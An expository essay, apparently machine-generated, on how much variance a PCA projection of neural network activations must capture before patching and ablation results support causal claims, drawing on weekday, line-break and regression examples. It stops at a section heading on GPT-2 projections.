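# How much variance a low-dimensional projection must capture before causal claims about neural representations hold

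## Activations, principal components and interventions in a subspace

Neural networks compute with long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers who want to know what a network has learned often begin by compressing these lists, usually with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which the data vary most. If the data form a recognisable shape when projected onto those directions, a researcher may change the activations along those directions only and watch the output. If the output changes, the researcher usually concludes that the shape is part of how the network produces its behaviour. But the projection leaves out some of the variation in the data, sometimes most of it, and researchers disagree about how much it can leave out before this causal conclusion fails.

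Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the use of PCA to describe a network's internal states back to 1991, when Jeffrey Elman applied it to a small recurrent network as it read sentences word by word. Intervening in the space those components span is much more recent. In the best-known example, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, gave two language models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In a few principal components of the models' internal state at the word "Monday", the seven days lay in a circle, in calendar order. When the researchers moved the state from one day's position on the circle to another's, the models' preferred answer shifted towards the one that fitted the new day.

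This shows at least that changing a few coordinates can change the answer. The further claims that the model uses the circle to work out the answer, and that the thousands of other dimensions do not matter here, need different experiments. Researchers are still running them. As late as October 2026, *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) examined whether the stretches of the circle between neighbouring days represent anything.

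### Principal components and the variance share

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes at one layer and token position. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the activation of most interest is usually the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the original token embedding (the vector that first represents the token) and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads from this sum through a linear map and adds its own output to it.

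Two consequences of this design explain why researchers look for subspaces rather than single coordinates. First, rotating the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so no individual coordinate is special. Second, the stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head (a component that moves information between token positions) often works with only 64 or 128. Different layers can therefore pass information through different subspaces of the same vector, and it is reasonable to hope that a low-dimensional subspace carries one particular kind of information, such as the day of the week.

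PCA is one way of looking for it. Take n activations h₁, …, hₙ, for instance one for each prompt in a set, and let h̄ be their average. The covariance matrix is

S = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)(hᵢ − h̄)ᵀ.

The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix S are the variances of the individual coordinates, and the other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. The variance of the data along a unit vector a is aᵀSa, and PCA finds the direction that maximizes it. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) show in *Principal component analysis* that this direction satisfies Sa = λa. It is therefore an eigenvector of S, a vector that S only stretches, and the stretching factor λ (the eigenvalue) equals the variance along it. This direction is the first principal component. The second has the largest variance among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. The first k components span the PCA subspace.

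The total variance is the sum of the diagonal entries of S, which is also the sum of all d eigenvalues, where d is the number of dimensions. The variance share of the first k components is therefore

(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d).

Any subspace has a variance share, whether or not it comes from PCA. If P is the matrix that projects vectors onto the subspace, the share is tr(PS)/tr(S), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. No k-dimensional subspace has a larger share than the one PCA finds.

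Suppose a network's activations have only three dimensions, and four prompts produce (4, 2, 1), (4, −2, −1), (−4, 2, −1) and (−4, −2, 1). The mean is zero and the coordinates are uncorrelated, so the principal components are the three axes. The variances along them are 64/3, 16/3 and 4/3, for a total of 28. The first component accounts for 76% of the variance, and the first two together account for 95%. Variance can be similarly concentrated in real data. Jolliffe and Cadima analyse nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth, and find that one component (roughly, overall size) accounts for 78.8% of the variance and a second (an aspect of shape) for 16.7%, so a two-dimensional plot of the teeth keeps more than 95% of the variance in the nine measurements.

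Of all k-dimensional flat approximations to a set of points, the PCA subspace retains the most variance, which means it gives the smallest sum of squared distances between the points and their projections. The calculation doesn't use any information about what the network does next, so the covariance matrix would be the same even if every later layer ignored the activation. The share of variance captured also depends on the set of vectors, and a different set of prompts would give a different figure for the same subspace. Jolliffe and Cadima describe the main uses of PCA as descriptive rather than inferential, and a causal claim requires more than PCA alone.

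### Patching, ablation and the rest of the activation

Adding a vector to an activation is an intervention, and so is patching, which replaces all or part of an activation with its value from another prompt and lets the computation continue. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with an example of factual recall. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites a chosen activation with the saved one, and records how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". The prompt that supplies the values is the source, and the prompt that receives them is the destination.

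A patch can detect only information that differs between two prompts, or two sets of prompts. The two prompts above differ only in the landmark, so a patch between them can locate information about the landmark, but not the fact that the sentence is in English or that it concerns a place. To find where the model stores the language, one would take the source activation from the same sentence in Italian.

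Ablation removes part of an activation without needing a second prompt, either by setting that part to zero (zero ablation) or by replacing it with its average over a dataset (mean ablation). Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. They generally prefer patching to both, since it can change one feature while controlling for others and tends to keep the model closer to its usual states. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, provides zero ablation for cases where no contrasting pair of prompts is available.

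Both techniques work on a subspace as well as on a whole activation. If h is the destination activation, h_source the source activation and P the projection onto the subspace, the patched activation is

h′ = h + P(h_source − h).

The formula subtracts the destination's own component in the subspace and adds the source's. For a single direction v of length one, it becomes h′ = h + (p_source − p)v, where p_source and p are the lengths of the source and destination activations along v. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses this form. The formula does not depend on how P was obtained. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) uses it to patch weekday and month prompts, with subspaces found by optimising for a causal effect instead of by PCA.

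Whatever lies outside the subspace is the complement, (I − P)h, where I is the identity matrix. In a model with thousands of dimensions the complement of a PCA subspace is nearly the whole space by dimension, even where it holds little of the variance. A researcher who patches a subspace has to do something with it, and there are three options. In the toy network, let the subspace be the first two components, the destination (4, 2, 1) and the source (−4, 2, −1):

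| Treatment of the complement | New activation | Toy result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the destination's | P h_source + (I − P)h | (−4, 2, 1) |
| Remove it, here by setting it to the average | P h_source + (I − P)h̄ | (−4, 2, 0) |
| Replace it with the source's | h_source | (−4, 2, −1) |

The top row is the ordinary subspace patch. The bottom row is a full patch, which replaces the entire activation and provides a reference effect for comparison with partial patches. Replacing the complement with that of a third, unrelated prompt can also test whether the effect depends on the complement's contents. The full patch is the only one in the table that yields an activation one of the four prompts actually produces.

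The weekday experiment uses all three treatments. Engels and colleagues set the activation's position in the plane of the circle to that of the new day, and set everything outside that plane to its average. They said that other parts of the activation might also encode the original day and interfere. For comparison, they patched the first five principal components while leaving the rest unchanged, and separately patched the entire layer. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) also used different treatments within one study. They moved activations along the weekday curve by changing 64 principal components and leaving the complement unchanged, but replaced the whole vector when moving activations in a straight line.

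### Four causal claims

With these tools one can separate claims that often travel together under a phrase like "the subspace is causal".

The weakest claim is that changing activations within the subspace can change behaviour. Any intervention inside the subspace can test this, whether the new value comes from another prompt or is one that no prompt would produce, and a single clear success is enough. Engels and colleagues made the more artificial kind of intervention when they swept the state over a grid of points inside and outside the circle. A success shows that later layers respond to the subspace, but not whether activations within it ordinarily differ between prompts, or what else the model responds to.

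A stronger claim is that the subspace alone is enough to produce the effect. To test this, researchers patch only the subspace, using activations from a source prompt, and divide the resulting change in output by the change from the full patch. This ratio is the recovered effect. If the full patch moves the model's preference between two answers by 8 units and the subspace patch moves it by 6, the recovered effect is 0.75. It is easy to confuse with the variance share, which is the fraction of the activations' total variance that lies in the subspace. A subspace may score high on one measure and low on the other, and much of the disagreement is over how often that happens and what to conclude when it does.

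The meaning of "enough" also depends on whether the researcher keeps or removes the complement. If the complement is kept, a high recovered effect means that the subspace is enough in the presence of everything else the destination prompt supplied, including any leftover trace of the original day. Removing the complement tests whether the subspace is enough without the details of the particular prompt. That test is harder in one respect, but it may also be easier because competing information is removed.

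To test the claim that the subspace is needed for the effect, the researcher ablates the subspace or patches in values from a prompt with a different answer, leaves the rest of the activation intact, and looks for a loss of the original behaviour. A related test patches only the complement, h′ = h + (I − P)(h_source − h). If the answer changes as much as under a full patch, the complement can carry the effect without the subspace.

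Whether a subspace is sufficient for a behaviour is independent of whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that depends on two others, A and B, and the same reasoning applies if A is a subspace and B its complement. If C requires both, restoring A alone in a run where both are wrong doesn't repair the behaviour, but damaging A in a normal run breaks it, so A is necessary but not sufficient. If C can work with either A or B alone, restoring A repairs the behaviour and damaging A does no harm, so A is sufficient but not necessary. The second case occurs in real networks, where some attention heads do little until another head fails and then take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. An ablation can therefore make a subspace look less important than it is in an undisturbed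 run.

The most ambitious claim is that the model ordinarily uses the subspace. This would make the subspace a mediator, a quantity inside the model through which an input affects the output. If the claim is true, changing "Monday" to "Thursday" in the prompt must change the coordinates in the subspace, and that change must be at least part of what changes the answer when nobody intervenes. Patches that use values from real prompts test this more directly than pushes to arbitrary points, and so does path patching, which lets a change reach only one chosen later component. Path patching can show whether component A affects the output through component B, or affects it directly while B only strengthens or weakens the signal. An ordinary patch can give the same result in both cases. No single intervention can establish what happens without interventions, so the claim also needs evidence about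 which earlier components write to the subspace and which later ones read from it.

Feucht and colleagues show that a picture of a model's representations can suggest a different computation from the one the model performs. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions like "what month is six months after August?". The model represents the months in a circle, but by their account it finds the answer by adding six and eight to get fourteen, rather than by moving around the circle. Later layers then convert fourteen to February.

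### Four views on the variance share

The share of variance a projection must capture depends partly on which of these claims is being made, and researchers have taken four broad positions. The first is that a projection should capture most of the variance before anyone draws conclusions from its structure, because the network may rely on what the projection leaves out. The second is that variance is the wrong measure, since a network can respond strongly to a direction that hardly varies and not respond to one that varies a great deal. The third is that causal claims should be judged by the results of interventions, whatever the share of variance. This fits the theory in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), in which a simple account of a network is faithful to the extent that interventions on the account and on the network have matching results. The fourth is that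 interventions alone are not enough, because a patch can produce the predicted behaviour through a route that the network does not normally use.

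## The view that a projection should capture most of the variance

A researcher who projects activations onto a few principal components does not know in advance what the discarded dimensions contain. They may hold noise, prompt details irrelevant to the task, or a second copy of the concept under study. Requiring the projection to keep 90% or 95% of the variance limits the discarded dimensions to the remaining 10% or 5%.

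Capturing most of the variance also makes the projection a more reliable picture of the activations. Over all pairs of activations, the average squared distance in the projection equals the variance share times the average squared distance in the full space. A projection with a 95% share loses only 5% of that average, but with a 30% share, points that look close together may be far apart in the full space, and an apparent circle may be a projection of a quite different shape. Choosing a cutoff beforehand also stops the researcher from trying different numbers of components until a pleasing shape appears.

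So far, the argument concerns only the projection. Extending it to the model's behaviour requires assuming that the later layers turn any small change in the activation into only a small change in the output.

### From dropped variance to output error

Let f be the function by which the later layers turn an activation h into an output, with the rest of the prompt held constant. The output could be the gap between the model's scores for two answers. Suppose the output changes by at most L per unit of movement, so that |f(h) − f(h′)| ≤ L‖h − h′‖ for any two activations. Now set the complement to its average, which gives ĥ = h̄ + P(h − h̄). The activation has moved by (I − P)(h − h̄), which lies entirely in the complement. Squaring the inequality and averaging over the data gives

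mean of (f(h) − f(ĥ))² ≤ L² × (dropped variance) = L²(1 − r)V,

where V is the total variance and r is the variance share. (The covariance matrix divides by n − 1 instead of n, which only makes the right-hand side slightly larger.) For a PCA subspace the dropped variance is λₖ₊₁ + … + λ_d, the sum of the discarded eigenvalues.

Nobody can improve this bound without knowing more about the network, because an output proportional to the length of the dropped part reaches it. PCA drops the least variance of any k-dimensional projection, so it gives the best guarantee if we know only L. This is the best justification we can see for the threshold rule.

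A similar bound applies to patching. A subspace patch and a full patch from the same source produce activations that differ by (I − P)(h_source − h). If the source and destination are independent draws from the same data, the average squared length of that difference is 2(1 − r)V, and the mean squared difference between the outputs is at most 2L²(1 − r)V. When this bound is small compared with the squared effect of the full patch, the recovered effect should be close to 1.

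How useful the guarantee is depends on L. Suppose the total variance is 100, and the projection keeps 95 and drops 5. Suppose also that the correct answer leads its rival by 4 units on every prompt, so an error must reach 4 to change the answer. If the mean squared error is E, at most a fraction E/16 of the prompts can have an error that large.

| L | Bound on mean squared error | Prompts whose answer could change | Variance share that would limit this to 5% of prompts |
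|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | at most 0.3% | 20% |
| 1 | 5 | at most 31% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 500 | no limit | 99.992% |

The share of variance that a projection must capture depends on L, so no single percentage is right for all networks, or even for all outputs of one network. When L = 0.1, a projection can safely discard most of the variance. When L = 10, even capturing 99% of the variance guarantees nothing, because the bound is then 100 and the answer could change on every prompt.

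The three-dimensional toy network from the previous section shows the worst case. Its first two components hold 95% of the variance. If the output is ten times the third coordinate, L is 10, and the projection sets the output to zero on every prompt. The mean squared error is then 100, equal to the output's entire variance.

The network's most sensitive direction determines L, while the most variable directions contribute most of V. If these directions differ, L²V can be so large that even a small percentage of it is large. A researcher can tighten the bound by replacing L with the network's sensitivity to movements within the complement, but must measure that sensitivity.

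*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports an experiment on GPT-2, a small language model whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. The study projected the activations in blocks 3 to 8 onto their leading principal components and measured perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among. Lower is better, and the unmodified model scored 47. Perplexity rose to 3,441 with 8 dimensions (about 95% of the variance), 524 with 64 (about 99%) and 145 with 256 (about 99.9%). These results show that 95% of the variance can be far too little to preserve a model's general behaviour. It might still be enough for a narrow task such as naming a weekday, which draws on far less information than predicting ordinary text.

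### Thresholds by convention

Researchers tend to choose the variance cutoff by convention. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), a study of the geometry of language models, keeps the fewest components that together capture at least 90% of the variance, and uses that number for its later geometric measurements unless it states otherwise.

Neuroscientists faced the same choice years earlier, and their cutoffs differ widely. In *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors*, Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2018) recorded from the motor cortex of three monkeys during wrist and grasping tasks. They kept 12 components so that they would capture at least 60% of the variance in every task, and captured 73.4% on average. They called the number "somewhat arbitrary" and repeated their analysis with 8 and 15 components, which did not change the results.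 That check seems to us a better justification for using 12 components than the 60% figure.

*Structure and variability of delay activity in premotor cortex* (Even-Chen, Sheffer and colleagues, 2019) used a 95% variance cutoff for recordings from two monkeys that were waiting for a signal to reach towards a target. This kept six components for one monkey and five for the other. A 90% cutoff would have kept four and three, respectively, and a 60% cutoff two and one. The researchers averaged all trials with the same target before applying PCA. The averaging removed the variation between trials, so their 95% and the other group's 60% are percentages of different quantities. It also removed variation related to the speed of the reach, and the researchers had to go back to the activity before PCA to find a direction related to speed.

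A fixed cutoff can also keep very different numbers of components at different layers of one model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the share of variance in the leading component at each layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using 65,705 activations from 88 articles. The leading component holds 5% of the variance in the embeddings, 93% at layer 4, and 6% after the final normalization step. In three untrained copies, it never holds much more than 5%. From layer 3 to layer 7 of the trained model, a 90% cutoff would keep only one direction, which cannot contain a circle. If the weekdays formed a circle in this model, a researcher who applied the cutoff to general text would miss it at those layers.

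The cutoff matters less when a theory predicts how many dimensions the representation should have. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on sequences from five hidden processes. Each token combined the outputs of all five, but nothing in the data marked it as a combination. Tracking the processes separately requires two dimensions for each, or 10 in total, while tracking every joint combination of their states requires 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

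The researchers plotted the cumulative share of variance against the number of components and compared the curve with both predictions. Capturing 95% of the variance should take 10 components under separate tracking and 135 under joint tracking. It took 11 in the trained model, down from about 100 before training. The predictions are so far apart that a somewhat different cutoff would probably have led to the same conclusion.

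In a further experiment, Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones, so that separate tracking would lose information useful for prediction. The models still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. With a lot of noise, they later expanded into more dimensions and recovered some of the lost information. So a subspace can hold 95% of a model's variance at one stage of training and still lack information that the model later learns to use. This evidence shows how activations are arranged in small models trained on artificial data, but it doesn't establish whether the 11 dimensions are enough to produce the model's predictions.

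### Interventions in subspaces that hold most of the variance

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, combined a 90% cutoff with an intervention. Their paper is mainly about sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. But they first wanted to establish that Llama-3.1-8B represents concepts such as temperature, age and colour along curves and surfaces (the "manifolds" of the title), and that these affect the model's output.

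For temperature, they used 150 prompts of the form "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside", with different numbers. They took the layer 19 activation at the last token, applied PCA, and kept enough components to explain 90% of the variance. They then sorted the prompts into five to ten temperature ranges, computed the centroid of each range, and placed five to ten evenly spaced points between neighbouring centroids. They added each point's offset from the overall mean to the activation of one prompt near the middle of the scale. They continued the sentence with ", which is" and recorded the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning".

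The probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected order as the offset moved along the path, and the same held for other concepts. This is good evidence that movement within the retained subspace can change the output. It is weaker evidence for the cutoff, because the experiment always kept 90% of the variance and so cannot show that 50% would have failed. The intervention also kept the part of the chosen prompt's representation that lies outside the subspace, so it did not test the subspace alone.

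In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width. The model has to track how many characters are already in the current line, although it receives only tokens. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer 2 residual stream over all tokens with the same number of characters so far in the line, which gave 150 centroids. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance of these centroids. The centroids form roughly a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three.

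They then tested the subspace in two ways:

- They set the leading components of the activation to zero at one early layer, and compared the damage with that from zeroing a random subspace of the same dimension. Removing the count components had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.
- They took a prompt whose last line had reached 42 characters, subtracted the centroid for the original count and added the centroid for another. They did this at three adjacent early layers and the last two tokens, once with the whole centroid vectors and once with only their six-dimensional part. The six-dimensional version was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

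The second test comes close to what the threshold view needs because it compares the subspace with the full vector. But the full vector here is a difference between averages, not the activation from another prompt, so both versions lack any information that the averaging removed. The researchers repeated the two tests on the number of characters left in the line, a related quantity for which two components hold 92% of the variance. Again, ablation mainly affected line breaks, and changing the estimate changed the model's prediction.

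Gurnee and colleagues also suggest why the smaller components might matter. A model that placed 150 counts along a straight line would need either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbouring counts. A curve through extra dimensions keeps neighbours apart without making the vectors long. If that is right, a projection onto the first two or three components would keep the approximate position in the line of text but lose some of the resolution needed to decide whether one more word fits. This is probably the best concrete argument for a high cutoff, although it applies to the variance between counts, not to the variance of activations in general.

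In a follow-up study, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar helix at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, where three components held 96.8% of the variance of the centroids. Ablating those components sharply increased the error in the position of line breaks, while ablating a random three-dimensional subspace had little or no effect. Further training on the line breaks themselves reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 4.6, and further training only to make the helix more regular reduced it to 7.3.

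But when they copied the improved helix coordinates from either version into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Three trained linear readouts defined those coordinates, so the patched space was not exactly the PCA subspace. Still, the result shows that a subspace can represent the count clearly, in a place where ablation does harm, without carrying most of a better model's improvement. In a parallel experiment on month arithmetic, patching the trained coordinates raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%, but patching a different small subspace, the 16 directions along which the two models differed most, recovered most of the improvement.

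*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) looked for the counting curve in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. The curve is clearest at layers 18 and 22, where it forms a smooth spiral in the first three components, but interventions on the subspace have a stronger effect in layers 0 to 5, where the curve looks more like a compressed line.

### Variance and the size of an ablation's effect

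Ablating a direction along which activations vary a lot moves them further than ablating one along which they hardly vary. Other things being equal, it should do more damage. If the output responds roughly linearly, replacing the coordinate along a direction by its average changes the output by a mean square of

(sensitivity along the direction)² × (variance along the direction).

*Variance Is Not Importance* defines importance as a similar product, variance times sensitivity. If sensitivity were the same in every direction, variance alone would correctly rank directions by the effect of ablating them. The study reports that sensitivity is roughly uniform across GPT-2's 768 dimensions when averaged over tokens, which gives some support for using variance as a first guess. But the average can hide large differences on particular tokens, and the study's projections did great damage by removing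 many low-variance dimensions together.

The same formula makes the usual comparison with random subspaces hard to interpret. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) notes about its own controls that a random subspace of matching dimension holds a very small share of an activation's variance. The average share is k/d, so three random dimensions out of 4,096 hold about 0.07%. Ablating them barely changes the activation, so it would be surprising if that did much harm. When ablating three leading components does more damage, the model may use those components for the task, or the disturbance may simply have been much larger. A control that removed a similar amount of variance along other directions would separate these explanations better.

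The character-counting result is less vulnerable to this problem than most, because the ablation mainly harmed predictions of line breaks. If the ablation had mattered only because of its size, it should have harmed other predictions too. Gurnee and colleagues also caution that a PCA subspace may be shared with unrelated features, so ablating it can remove those features as well. They consider this less likely for the character count, since the model uses that subspace on nearly every token.

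### What a threshold can guarantee

A high variance share can support the claim that the subspace alone is enough to produce an effect, if someone has also measured how sensitive the output is to changes outside the subspace. Together, these measurements limit only the average error over prompts like those in the dataset. A few prompts may still have large errors, and a different kind of prompt may vary along directions that the projection left out.

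No variance share can show that the subspace is necessary, since the discarded 5% may contain another copy of the weekday. A high share also doesn't identify which retained directions matter. A subspace with 95% of the variance might mostly reflect topic and sentence length, with the weekday in one of its smallest components, and a successful patch of the whole subspace would not reveal this.

A projection that captures less variance than the cutoff may still support a causal claim. If the subspace's complement has no effect on the later layers, dropping it causes no error, even when the subspace holds only a tenth of the variance.

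## The view that variance says little about causal role

Critics of variance thresholds argue that a direction's share of the variance is a poor guide to how much it matters, because the output is far more sensitive to some directions than to others. If the output were equally sensitive to all of them, variance alone would rank them correctly.

### Variance and sensitivity in a linear readout

The simplest case is an output that depends linearly on the activation, y = w · h, where w is a fixed vector of weights. Let v₁, …, v_d be the principal components, λᵢ the variance along vᵢ, and wᵢ = w · vᵢ the output's weight on that component. Coordinates along different principal components are uncorrelated, so their contributions to the variance of y add up:

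Var(y) = wᵀSw = λ₁w₁² + … + λ_d w_d².

A linear output's sensitivity to a component is its weight on that component, and each component contributes its variance times its squared weight to the output's variance. For example, a network might have three components with variances of 90, 9 and 1, and an output with weights of 0.1, 0 and 3 on them.

| Component | Share of activation variance | Weight | Contribution to output variance | Share of output variance |
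|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1 | 90 × 0.01 = 0.9 | 9% |
| 2 | 9% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 1% | 3 | 1 × 9 = 9 | 91% |

A projection onto the first two components would meet even a 99% threshold, yet it would lose 91% of the output variance. Patching gives a similar result. If the source and destination differ by 9 along the first component and by 1 along the third, a full patch changes the output by 0.9 + 3 = 3.9. Patching the first two components changes it by 0.9, a recovered effect of 0.23, while patching the third alone recovers 0.77. (The error bound in the previous section still holds, because the output's high sensitivity allows an error this large.)

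The best one-dimensional subspace for this output is the line along w. It holds only 1.1% of the variance, but projecting onto it leaves y unchanged. Raising the variance of the second component from 9 to 9,000 would cut that share to about 0.01%, and raising it further could make the share as small as one likes. The output would not change, because its weight on that component is zero. So a subspace needs no minimum share of the variance to determine an output.

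In a real network the output f is not linear, so the gradient ∇f(h) replaces w and the formula becomes an approximation for small changes in h. The gradient measures how fast the output changes with each coordinate of the activation. It differs from prompt to prompt, so a direction may matter for some prompts and not for others. It also differs between outputs, even though a set of activations has only one covariance matrix. For example, a direction that is irrelevant to the choice of weekday might determine the tense of a verb.

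### Principal components in regression

Statisticians met the same problem in principal component regression, which replaces a set of correlated predictor variables with their principal components. In *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, Jolliffe (1982) objected to the growing habit of keeping the components with large variance and dropping the rest. Several early proponents of the method had instead wanted to judge each component by its association with the variable they were predicting. One textbook defended the habit on the grounds that nature is "tricky, but not downright mean". Jolliffe responded with four examples in which components with small variance were important predictors.

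In a chemical engineering dataset, one of the important components accounted for 0.06% of the variance. In an economic dataset, a component with 0.04% of the variance belonged in the regression. A study that predicted monsoon onset from ten weather variables found that the component with the smallest variance was the third most important predictor.

The fourth example shows how this can happen. Airports need to predict the height of the cloud base, which depends on the humidity near the ground. One measure of humidity is the difference between the surface temperature and the dewpoint, the temperature at which the air would be saturated with water. The two temperatures usually rise and fall together, so most of the variance lies along their sum rather than their difference. If they had equal variances and a correlation of 0.98, the difference would hold 1% of the total. Jolliffe tested this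 on data from Cardiff Airport for 1966 to 1973, with sea-surface temperature as an additional variable. The last principal component, which was approximately the difference between the surface temperature and the dewpoint, held 0.4% of the variance but was easily the most important predictor.

The same thing could happen in a network whenever a later layer compares two quantities that usually move together. The case against dropping small components is stronger for networks than for regression in two respects. A statistician has a practical reason to drop the smallest components, because their weights must be estimated from data and the estimates become less reliable as variance shrinks, but a researcher with access to a network can compute the gradient directly from the later layers. The gradient also gives the effect of a small intervention, whereas a regression weight may reflect only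 an association.

### Methods that combine variance and sensitivity

Engineers have built sensitivity into their methods for reducing the number of dimensions. Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013), in *Active subspace methods in theory and practice*, consider simulations with too many input parameters to explore exhaustively. They compute the gradient of the simulation's output at many input points and average its product with itself:

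C = E[∇f ∇fᵀ].

Each eigenvalue of this matrix is the average squared rate at which f changes along the corresponding eigenvector. The leading eigenvectors span what they call the active subspace. In their first example, f(x₁, x₂) = exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂), the output changes fastest along (0.7, 0.3) and not at all at right angles to it, so f depends only on 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂. If the eigenvalues of all the remaining eigenvectors are zero, f doesn't change along any of them.

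For the linear readout above, the two matrices are

S = [90, 0, 0; 0, 9, 0; 0, 0, 1] and C = wwᵀ = [0.01, 0, 0.3; 0, 0, 0; 0.3, 0, 9],

with semicolons between the rows. The leading eigenvector of S is the first axis, and the leading eigenvector of C is almost exactly the third. But C has the opposite fault to S. The data determine where one evaluates the gradient, and otherwise C ignores how far the activations move. A direction with a weight of 100 would come first in C even if the activations never varied along it, in which case it would explain none of the ordinary differences in output.

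Balanced truncation uses both factors. It was developed to simplify linear control systems, and *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation* (2022) adapts it to nonlinear ones, using the covariance of the system's states as S and the corresponding matrix for gradients as C. A change of coordinates h = Th̃ turns S into T⁻¹ST⁻ᵀ and C into TᵀCT. The method uses a T that makes both the same diagonal matrix, then drops the coordinates with the smallest diagonal entries. The squared diagonal entries are the eigenvalues of SC, which are the same in every coordinate system. In the example, the only nonzero eigenvalue is 9.9, the variance of the output.

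A coordinate's share of the variance can change even when the function the network computes does not. Suppose we multiplied the third coordinate by ten and divided the corresponding weight in the next layer by ten. The network would compute the same function, but the variance along that coordinate would rise from 1 to 100, and its share from 1% to 50%. This is perhaps the most basic objection to inferring causal importance from variance, although it applies less cleanly to transformers. Their normalization steps depend on the length of the whole activation, so rescaling one direction would usually change the computation too.

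### Features with little variance that networks use

Ordinary training can produce large gaps between variance and causal role. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two independent features of a list of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one particular digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks had a separate output for each feature and learned both perfectly, as tested on inputs not seen in training.

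The researchers then examined the last layer before the outputs, where each feature's only remaining role is to determine one output through a linear readout. They used linear regression to predict the activations from each feature and recorded the fraction of variance explained. The easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one only about 5%, according to the figures in a later paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025). In a plot of the first two principal components, the activations formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature had no clear influence.

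To test whether the network used these representations, Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the predicted activations with a feature present and with it absent, and added or subtracted multiples of this vector. Moving along the easy feature's vector flipped the network's answer about the easy feature on every test item and left its answers about the hard feature unchanged. Moving along the hard feature's vector did the reverse, unless the movement was extremely large. Flipping the answers about the hard feature also took a much smaller movement.

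The formula predicts that last result. Suppose the network separates the two possible answers by the same margin for both features. The activations are closer together along the hard feature's direction, so the output must be more sensitive there. If the easy feature has ten times the variance, its activations are about three times as far apart, and a threefold difference in sensitivity would offset this. The two features could then contribute equally to their outputs.

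When the researchers kept only the first two principal components, the network identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Dropping the leading components reduced accuracy more on the easy feature than on the hard one. Adding more easy features to the task pushed the hard one into even later components, so the number of components needed for one feature can depend on what else the network has learned.

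The gap has at least two causes. Networks usually learn the easy feature first, and training them on the hard one first narrowed the gap. Networks can also compute the hard feature in several ways, each of which leaves a different pattern in the activations, so a regression on the feature's final value misses some of the variance that comes from computing it. The gap vanished when the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted all patterns in its four input digits.

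Other properties had similar effects. Features present in only 10% of the training examples had less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. In transformers, features that the model reported earlier in its output tended to have more variance.

The direction of the bias varies. Some image networks without skip connections (which carry information past layers) represented colour most strongly, while networks with skip connections represented shape most strongly, though it was the hardest feature to learn. Certain combinations of training methods gave the hard digit feature slightly more variance than the easy one. A researcher therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that small components hold the difficult computations.

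These experiments are strong evidence against ranking features by variance, and against trusting a two-dimensional plot to show everything the network uses. They are weaker evidence against a high variance threshold, since a projection that captures 95% of the variance might have kept the components that carry the hard feature. The networks were also small, and the researchers trained them to report exactly two known features.

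In their later paper, Lampinen and colleagues extend the warning to neuroscience, where many analyses besides PCA use explained variance as a proxy for importance. For instance, a network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. Their extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that stays encrypted, so the visible patterns bear little relation to what the system computes. But they don't conclude that studying representations is useless. They count a pattern of activity as a representation if researchers can reliably read the information from it and intervening on it changes behaviour as expected. A low-variance pattern can meet both conditions.

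### A second look at the GPT-2 projections

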